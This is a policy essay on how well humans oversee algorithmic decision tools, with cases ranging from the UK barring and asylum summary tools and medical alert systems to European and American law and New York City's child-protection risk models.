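The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) now gives its caseworkers summaries of this kind. The agency decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults, and almost 110,000 people are on its lists. Employers must refer staff who may pose a risk. DBS says caseworkers first check whether a case falls within the agency's legal powers, and only cases that meet the criteria go further.

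In October 2026 the agency published a transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. British public bodies write these records to a common template, available on the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. Illingworth (2026) quotes the record at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. In the tool, one model finds relevant passages in the evidence, another describes the images, and a third writes a summary that cites the source document for each point. Caseworkers see the summary when they first open a case that arrived through the online portal.

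About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month, or about 75 each. They still make every decision and have to review the original evidence. The record lists relying too much on the summaries as a risk, which the agency addresses through training, guidance, management oversight and quality checks.

Automated checks test whether the text follows from the passages the software found but, as Illingworth points out, not whether those were the right passages. A summary could leave out a crucial page and still pass, with every citation correct, and the caseworker might then close a case about a dangerous person. Caseworkers must still read the evidence, so Illingworth goes too far in concluding that the agency has decided the pages are not worth a person's time. But it is unclear whether caseworkers read the evidence as closely as before.

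The agency tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and roughly 140 real cases, and has published no accuracy figure. Even if all 140 summaries had been perfect, the test would have ruled out only error rates above about 2%, and a 2% error rate would mean errors in roughly 25 cases a month. People reading long files miss pages too, so the agency would also need to know how many important facts caseworkers overlooked before they had summaries.

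Results from another British tool are a reason for caution. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. In the pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group. After the national launch in April 2026, experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced up to July. Of 203 checked summaries, 45 (22%) failed, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so the 9% and 22% rates may not measure the same thing. Applicants can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary.

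DBS's *How to make a good quality barring referral* advises employers to send first-hand witness accounts instead of summaries. By the same reasoning, caseworkers could read the main statements first, then use the summary to check for anything they missed. This would save less time. A quicker safeguard would be to list the pages the summary doesn't cite, so that caseworkers know where to look for omissions.

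### Too many alerts and too few errors

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold they studied, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays while missing 67% of patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, so dismissing an alert would usually have been correct.

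A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was not necessarily careless, but clinicians who get used to dismissing alerts can also dismiss the few that matter. A hospital can raise the threshold for alerts or interrupt clinicians only for the most serious warnings, but it will then miss some cases that the extra alerts would have caught.

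A very accurate model creates a different problem, because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half the cases showed cancer. Someone who reviews a model that errs once in 50 cases may become less watchful in the same way.

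Airports add fake images of weapons to the bags that screeners see on their monitors. A hospital or platform could likewise mix in cases where the model's answer is known to be wrong. This would keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch, but it takes time and could annoy people who feel their employer is trying to trick them.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to notice the model's errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

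In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If using the AI caused the fall, then along with its benefits it made the doctors less able to find adenomas themselves, which matters whenever the software is switched off or misses one.

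The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also lower than the unaided rate in the first. That difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with a change in workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much skill.

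The worry is greater for reviewers who never learn to work without the tool. At least four of the nine Allegheny screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without it. Regular sessions without the tool would preserve skills and reveal any decline, but if the tool improves decisions, the people whose cases are used for practice may get worse ones. Practicing on old cases with known outcomes avoids that problem.

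### Moderators and disturbing material

Content moderators may spend their shifts looking at murders, child abuse and suicide. In a survey of 213 moderators by Spence and colleagues (2024), those who saw disturbing material more often reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma. This is what one would expect if the material does harm, though a survey can't establish cause. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators, and to provide counselling and tools that mute videos and show them in black and white.

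Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) tested such tools with moderators doing live reviews and found that greyscale images reduced the emotional impact, while fully blurred images were hard to work with. A model could instead describe a video in words so that the moderator doesn't have to watch it. The moderator would then depend on the description, just as the barring caseworkers depend on their summaries.

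Automation can spare moderators much of this material, but the material may also make up a larger share of what they still review. If models remove clear violations and approve harmless posts, moderators lose the easy cases that used to give them a break. Limits on exposure, rotation between queues and lower productivity targets would all help, though each requires more staff to review the same number of posts.

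The table sets the main design choices against one another.

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the score | An independent opinion, and a record of what the score changed | People may reject good advice |
| Display only confident predictions | Attention, and judgment on borderline cases | A missing flag can reassure wrongly |
| List the factors behind a score | The chance to spot wrong inputs | Reading time, and some misleading factors |
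| Require a reason or approval to override | Against the error the agency fears most | Pressure to agree when the model is wrong |
| Decide as a team | Against one person's oversight or bias | Staff time, and some independence |
| Allow more time per case | Careful checking of the evidence | Longer waits or more staff |
| Give reviewers a machine-written summary | Time, and against facts lost in a long file | Omissions that reviewers may not notice |
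| Send fewer alerts | Attention to the serious ones | Some missed cases |
| Mix in known errors | Vigilance, and a measure of it | Reviewers' time and goodwill |
| Practise without the model | The skill to work alone and catch errors | Time, and possibly worse decisions on live cases |
| Limit exposure to disturbing material | Moderators' health | More staff, and sometimes less detail to judge by |

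## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

Most of these design choices are meant to help reviewers make better decisions. An agency may also keep a person in the loop so that someone is accountable for each decision, or because the people affected have a claim to be heard by a human. Either reason can hold even if the model would make fewer mistakes alone.

Suppose a hospital's model makes better decisions without a physician, but one day it wrongly discharges a patient. The family will want someone to explain what happened and put it right. Nobody can sue a model or take away its licence, but a physician who approved the discharge can answer for it, even if such approvals don't improve decisions on average.

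Many people would think a parent accused of neglect should have a hearing even if it didn't improve the decision. The parent may want to tell somebody what happened and have that person take it seriously. Listening may also improve the decision, because the parent knows things that the agency doesn't.

A reviewer who reads a file without speaking to the family may make the decision more accurate, but doesn't give the family a hearing. An appeal can provide that hearing without requiring a person in every first decision. Where human review makes decisions worse, an agency could automate the first decision and use people for appeals. That works better for a deleted post than for a child's removal from home, which an appeal can't fully undo.

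It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a decision only if they had the time, information and authority to decide differently.

### What European law requires

The main laws cover different settings and involve a person at different points.

| Rule | Setting | When a person is involved |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about individuals in any of the three settings | Before the decision, or at the individual's request |
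| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, including much medical software | While the system is in use |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Online platforms | When a user complains |
| California's insurance law | Decisions on whether treatment is medically necessary | Before an insurer refuses treatment |
| US rules on decision-support software | Software that advises clinicians | When a clinician considers the advice |

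Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to or that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. The limits are stricter for health data.

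The word "solely" is a weakness in the rule, because an organisation could claim human involvement by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. European regulators say that such token approval doesn't count.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman who had been refused a loan had asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions. If the court had accepted that argument, the agency could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the last step to the bank, and the bank might not have been able to explain the score.

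The ruling concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a risk score at a European hotline, depending on how staff used it. The teams in Grimon and Mills' trial investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children about equally often, so they probably did not draw strongly on the score. A rule requiring an investigation above a certain score would be much closer to the SCHUFA case.

The EU AI Act sets more detailed duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them and must inform the individuals affected (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

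These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The first group includes software that prioritises emergency patients. The second generally includes mammography software, which is a medical device. Content moderation and child protection screening are not on the act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties may not apply to hotline scores at all.

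Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that being aware of the bias isn't enough to prevent it. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

For platforms, the Digital Services Act relies more on disclosure and appeals. Article 15 requires all but the smaller companies to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year. It doesn't specify how to measure the error rate, so a platform might use the share of removals reversed on appeal, which can be far below the true rate. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a post to tell the user why, and whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision.

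Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain, which may reveal some errors that ordinary appeals miss. The platform can't decide complaints by automation alone. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, though "supervise" could allow a fairly light check. Still, a model can remove millions of posts without human review, and each affected user can then request that review. This right remains useful even if language models make fewer errors than moderators, as they did in Meta's internal tests.

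### What American law requires in healthcare

Since January 2025, California has limited how health insurers use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. A program can help with the review, but it can't deny, delay or change treatment based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history. The program also can't base its assessment solely on data about a group of patients.

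This law specifies who must decide and what they must consider, but not how long they must spend. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is hardly enough time to consider a patient's history. Cigna disputed the report.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but a 2016 law exempts some programs that advise clinicians. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions for this exemption:

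1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a clinician without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment.
4. It enables the clinician to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

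Mammography programs can't qualify because they analyse images, and sepsis alarms can't because they support urgent decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that automation bias gets worse when clinicians have no time to consider other information. They contrast a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble with one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours. The FDA would focus its oversight on the second.

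A program that gives only one recommendation fails the third condition. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This could include software that suggests a single diagnosis from symptoms and laboratory results when the alternatives are very unlikely.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the program, and that the program identify any relevant patient information that is missing. This information should help a careful clinician, but the exemption depends on whether the software is intended to make independent review possible. Developers don't have to show that clinicians catch its mistakes.

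None of the laws in the table applies to a child abuse hotline in the United States.

### The argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examines 41 laws, proposals and other official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automation, 14 emphasise that staff can use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The argument has four premises:

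1. Governments rely on human oversight to justify using algorithms that they wouldn't trust to decide alone.
2. People can't reliably provide the oversight that these policies expect of them.
3. A duty of oversight therefore makes flawed algorithms look safe, and agencies adopt tools they should have improved or rejected.
4. The duty also shifts responsibility from the officials and companies behind an algorithm to the staff who use it.

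For the second premise, Green cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores were low enough for release. In some places, they have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

*State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, illustrates the third premise. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, it needs to be accurate and fair, which a judge's discretion doesn't ensure.

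For the fourth premise, Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the chief and the companies that built the system chose to use it and are therefore more responsible than the officers.

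The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of misplaced blame a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators got much of the blame, although the panel had misled them.

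Green concludes that agencies should have to justify in writing why they want to use an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that their staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body should approve the plan before the agency uses the algorithm. Green calls this institutional oversight.

### How well the premises hold up

The second premise is too broad. Green acknowledges that hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the tool's errors. Radiologists in Sweden's MASAI trial cleared most of the women with the program's top score and still found more cancers than standard double reading did. But inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment corrected only a fifth of the wrong suggestions. People seem to oversee a model better when they have other evidence to check it against and enough skill to interpret that evidence.

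This supports Green's demand for evidence about each tool more than it supports general pessimism about people. The Allegheny case also gives Green a better argument than the concession suggests. The workers made sensible decisions about many individual families, but the tool kept displaying wrong scores for two and a half years. An agency can't expect people who review one case at a time to discover a broken database query.

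The third premise is harder to test. Green gives examples in which officials used human oversight to defend a questionable algorithm, but doesn't show that they would otherwise have rejected it. The FDA's exemption fits the premise fairly well, because it frees some software from device regulation if a clinician can review the output. Utah's prescription programme fits less well, because doctors' checks of the first renewals provide some of the evidence that Green wants agencies to have.

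Green would have staff keep making the decisions alone until experiments show that an algorithm helps them. But staff make mistakes too, and delay could harm children if the tool works. Laboratory experiments may also be a poor guide, since wrong scores misled Allegheny's workers much less than one might have expected from the experiments with doctors. Grimon and Mills could measure children's hospital visits only because a county was using a score on real cases. A randomised trial with a fixed end date would be a reasonable compromise, since the agency would have to produce evidence before adopting the tool permanently.

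The fourth premise doesn't depend on the second. Even if staff caught most errors, it would be unfair to blame them for a threshold, a caseload or a data fault they couldn't control. Some of Allegheny's staff already felt pressure to follow scores they disagreed with.

Doctors may feel similar pressure. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it than if the system had missed it too. Radiologists who expect this may order more tests for women they think are healthy.

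Front-line staff should still sometimes be held responsible. A screener who ignores a clear account of abuse because the score is low has made a serious mistake. But managers should answer for thresholds and workloads. Developers should answer for faults in the software, and it would be unfair to blame a screener for a flag that the tool failed to display.

### New York City's child protection algorithms

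New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) started using a predictive model in 2018 and now has six tools, which the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation describes in *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

| Tool | What it predicts | How ACS uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Confirmed physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | To choose which open investigations get an extra review |
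| Family conferences | A confirmed allegation within 24 months | To choose which families' planning meetings get a specialist |
| Housing | A successful application to a homeless shelter within 12 months | As one way to find families for 100 housing vouchers |
| Service use | A confirmed allegation within 24 months of the end of services | To find low-risk families who have received services for a long time |
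| Provider scorecard | A confirmed allegation within 24 months of the start of services | To compare service providers whose families have similar risks |
| Caseloads | Open investigations in each borough | To decide where to send new social workers |

State auditors asked ACS whether the public could examine the safety model or complain about it. According to Vice, the agency answered that "there would be no basis for a complaint", because the model only prioritises cases for staff to review. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reports this as a claim that the algorithms need no public oversight. That goes somewhat further than the quoted reply.

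The argument works well for the caseload forecast, which makes no prediction about a particular family. It is much weaker for the safety model, whose ranking largely determines which families get an extra review. ACS conducts about 50,000 investigations a year and can give about 3,000 of them this review, so it selects those with the highest predicted risk. Staff decide what to do in the review, and The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) found that a senior specialist can direct investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or consulting the agency's family court lawyers.

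ACS needs some way to choose cases for extra review, and its internal audit found that the model predicted harm in past cases better than older criteria, such as whether a child was under a year old. The review may also protect a child or correct a careless investigation. The agency doesn't show the scores to reviewers or investigators, which should reduce automation bias. But reviewers who know how ACS selects cases can infer that the model ranked each case near the top.

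Most of the predictions are wrong, as the internal audit acknowledged, which is expected when severe harm is so rare. Whether the reviews are still worthwhile depends on how much they help or harm families. ACS told The Markup it had not studied this because an experiment wasn't feasible. However, ACS could compare investigations ranked just above the cutoff with those just below, without withholding a review from anyone who would normally get one. This might take several years of data.

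### What a family can learn or contest

A family can learn from the city's annual report that the tools exist, what they predict and roughly what data they use, but it can't find out its own score or whether the safety model selected its case. The Markup found that ACS doesn't tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said nothing in the evidence its lawyers receive suggests that ACS used such a tool.

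The agency's internal audit, which The Markup obtained through a public records request, showed that the safety model used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and the number of siblings. ACS has since retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022. According to the city's latest report, the model uses only the agency's own administrative data. The report doesn't list the variables, so the public can't tell whether the model still uses neighbourhood.

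Parents can dispute an allegation in family court, but they can't effectively challenge a selection they don't know about. If they knew, the data would probably be the most useful thing to check. The version of the model that The Markup examined counted earlier calls about a child. Jasmine Mitchell, a mother in Brooklyn, told The Markup that ACS had investigated her twice and found nothing. She blamed the calls on a former boyfriend and a business partner. If she is right, two false reports could have made her family more likely to face extra scrutiny in any later investigation. A parent might also notice that the agency had confused two people or recorded an old case as open.

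A violent parent who learned during an investigation that ACS considered a child to be at high risk might threaten the child or hide evidence. That danger could justify waiting until the case has closed to tell the parent, or telling only the family's lawyer, but it doesn't justify never telling anyone or keeping the list of variables secret.

A 2019 executive order in New York City required a process for resolving complaints about the city's algorithms, but Mayor Eric Adams removed the requirement in January 2022, according to Vice. In November 2025 the New York City Council (2025) voted to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which can require corrective action. The office's duties include receiving complaints from the public, according to the bill summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024).

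The city was supposed to open the office by June 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported in September that the budget included six positions, but that the city had announced nothing more about the office's work. A follow-up state audit in August found that the city still had no formal process for public concerns about AI. Even when the office opens, families will struggle to complain about the safety model unless ACS starts telling them when the model has selected their case.
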